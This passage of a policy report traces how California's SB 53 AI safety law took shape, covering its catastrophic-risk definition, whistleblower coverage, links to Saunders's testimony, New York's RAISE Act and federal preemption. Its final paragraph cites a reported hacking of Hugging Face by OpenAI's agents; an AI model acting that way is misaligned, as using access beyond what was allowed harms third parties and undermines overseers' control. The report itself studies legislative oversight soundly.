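An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required developers to disclose how much time outside assessors had with a model before its release and any limits on what the assessors could tell the public. Companies would have had to report cases like METR's six days with o1-preview, which the public knows about only because METR and OpenAI chose to disclose the dates of METR's access. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, one of several changes they made in response to the bill's opponents.

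The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Despite the similar wording, this differs from OpenAI's finding, which Saunders passed on, that o1 could help people who were already experts. The law covers expert-level help to anyone, but excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

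Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for not requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. A developer must follow a framework that it writes and can revise. This makes the company's promises legally binding without specifying what they should be. Saunders's proposal to the Senate had the same weakness.

### Who may report a danger

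SB 53 protects fewer people than Saunders wanted. A "covered employee" is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The July version of the bill also covered contractors, but the final version does not.

A covered employee may report either of two things, given reasonable cause to believe it:

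- the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has broken the law's rules on disclosure

The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that they must give the reporting employee monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to directors and officers, except any the employee has accused.

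A tester on OpenAI's Preparedness team would almost certainly have qualified. Saunders's own case is less clear. His team studied how to keep control of very capable systems, which could count as addressing the risk of an incident, but he spent much of his time on research tools rather than on assessing particular models. An engineer who noticed the security weaknesses Saunders described to the senators might not have qualified if safety was not part of the job.

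The law helps with his complaint that employees had nobody to call. It gives them a clear contact in the attorney general, who must report to the legislature every year on the disclosures the office has reviewed. But Saunders asked for a contact with the expertise to understand the problem, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to hire AI specialists.

The narrowing drew criticism. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights, but thought the law fell short overall. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, tried to find out who had asked for the late changes. Wiener said he could not remember the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved.

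### Where SB 53 came from

Wiener and the legislature's committees credited the expert group. The Assembly committee wrote in September that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and in July it also named SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as inspirations. Saunders is not among the eight supporters who praise the bill in *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyses the whistleblower section in detail but does not mention Saunders, the US Senate hearing or o1.

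The OpenAI biological ratings that affected the bill came after o1's. The expert group quoted the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Assembly committee repeated this warning in July, along with a similar one from Google about cyberattacks. It observed that both companies had described their risks in terms of thresholds, and Wiener agreed to make developers disclose theirs. The final bill still required developers to explain their thresholds.

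A company published a rating, experts quoted it, and a committee gave it as a reason for an amendment, which is much better evidence of influence than anything connecting SB 53 with Saunders. The rating was also about novices, whereas Saunders had told the Senate about experts.

The committee's main example of biological risk was an earlier exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to get instructions for making them. Like OpenAI's written tests, the exercise measured access to information, not whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

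Saunders more plausibly influenced the whistleblower section, through the open letter of June 2024. The bill's sponsoring organisations told the Senate committee that non-disparagement agreements could silence employees and that dangerous conduct at AI companies might break no law. The letter's signatories had made both points. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) likewise presents the protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

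The testimony repeated those arguments to a different legislature and could have reinforced them, but nobody involved in SB 53 is on record as saying it did. The public record is also incomplete. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for documents showing who had influenced the law, the state Senate's rules committee supplied letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener.

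### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still revising SB 53. In July, the California Assembly committee compared the two bills and described a version of the RAISE Act that required independent audits and protected contractors as well as employees. That version would have given developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

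Transformer (2025), a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the act into a copy of California's SB 53. She signed the act later that month, after she and the legislature agreed on changes.

There is no documented link between the RAISE Act and Saunders's testimony. The act's safety plans and audits resemble his requests for transparency and third-party testing, but SB 1047 included both before he testified. SB 1047 is therefore a more likely model for the original bill, and Hochul clearly modeled her changes on SB 53.

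### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress and the White House both tried to limit state regulation of AI in 2025. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* contrasted the California experts' report with a proposal in the federal budget bill to ban state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and on whether states back down.

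Federal lawmakers could also replace state laws with a national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 in November 2025 to argue against using it as the model, since a weak national rule could prevent states from adopting stronger ones. In 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo had accepted that Congress might one day override California, but they did not think this was a reason for the state to wait.

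As of 26 January 2026, Saunders's former employer, OpenAI, was the only developer publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds in SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

OpenAI's public position had also changed since its letter against SB 1047. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company supported mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and state legislation "until Congress acts". Saunders had asked the Senate for such rules two years earlier, but Lehane attributed the new policy to a new stage in AI's capabilities.

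The California and New York laws were still in place in September 2026, and Illinois had by then adopted its own. That month, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called for an independently verified agreement among AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models. In their joint press release, they cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Any bill in Congress to override the state laws would face the same January 2027 deadline as the other federal bills.
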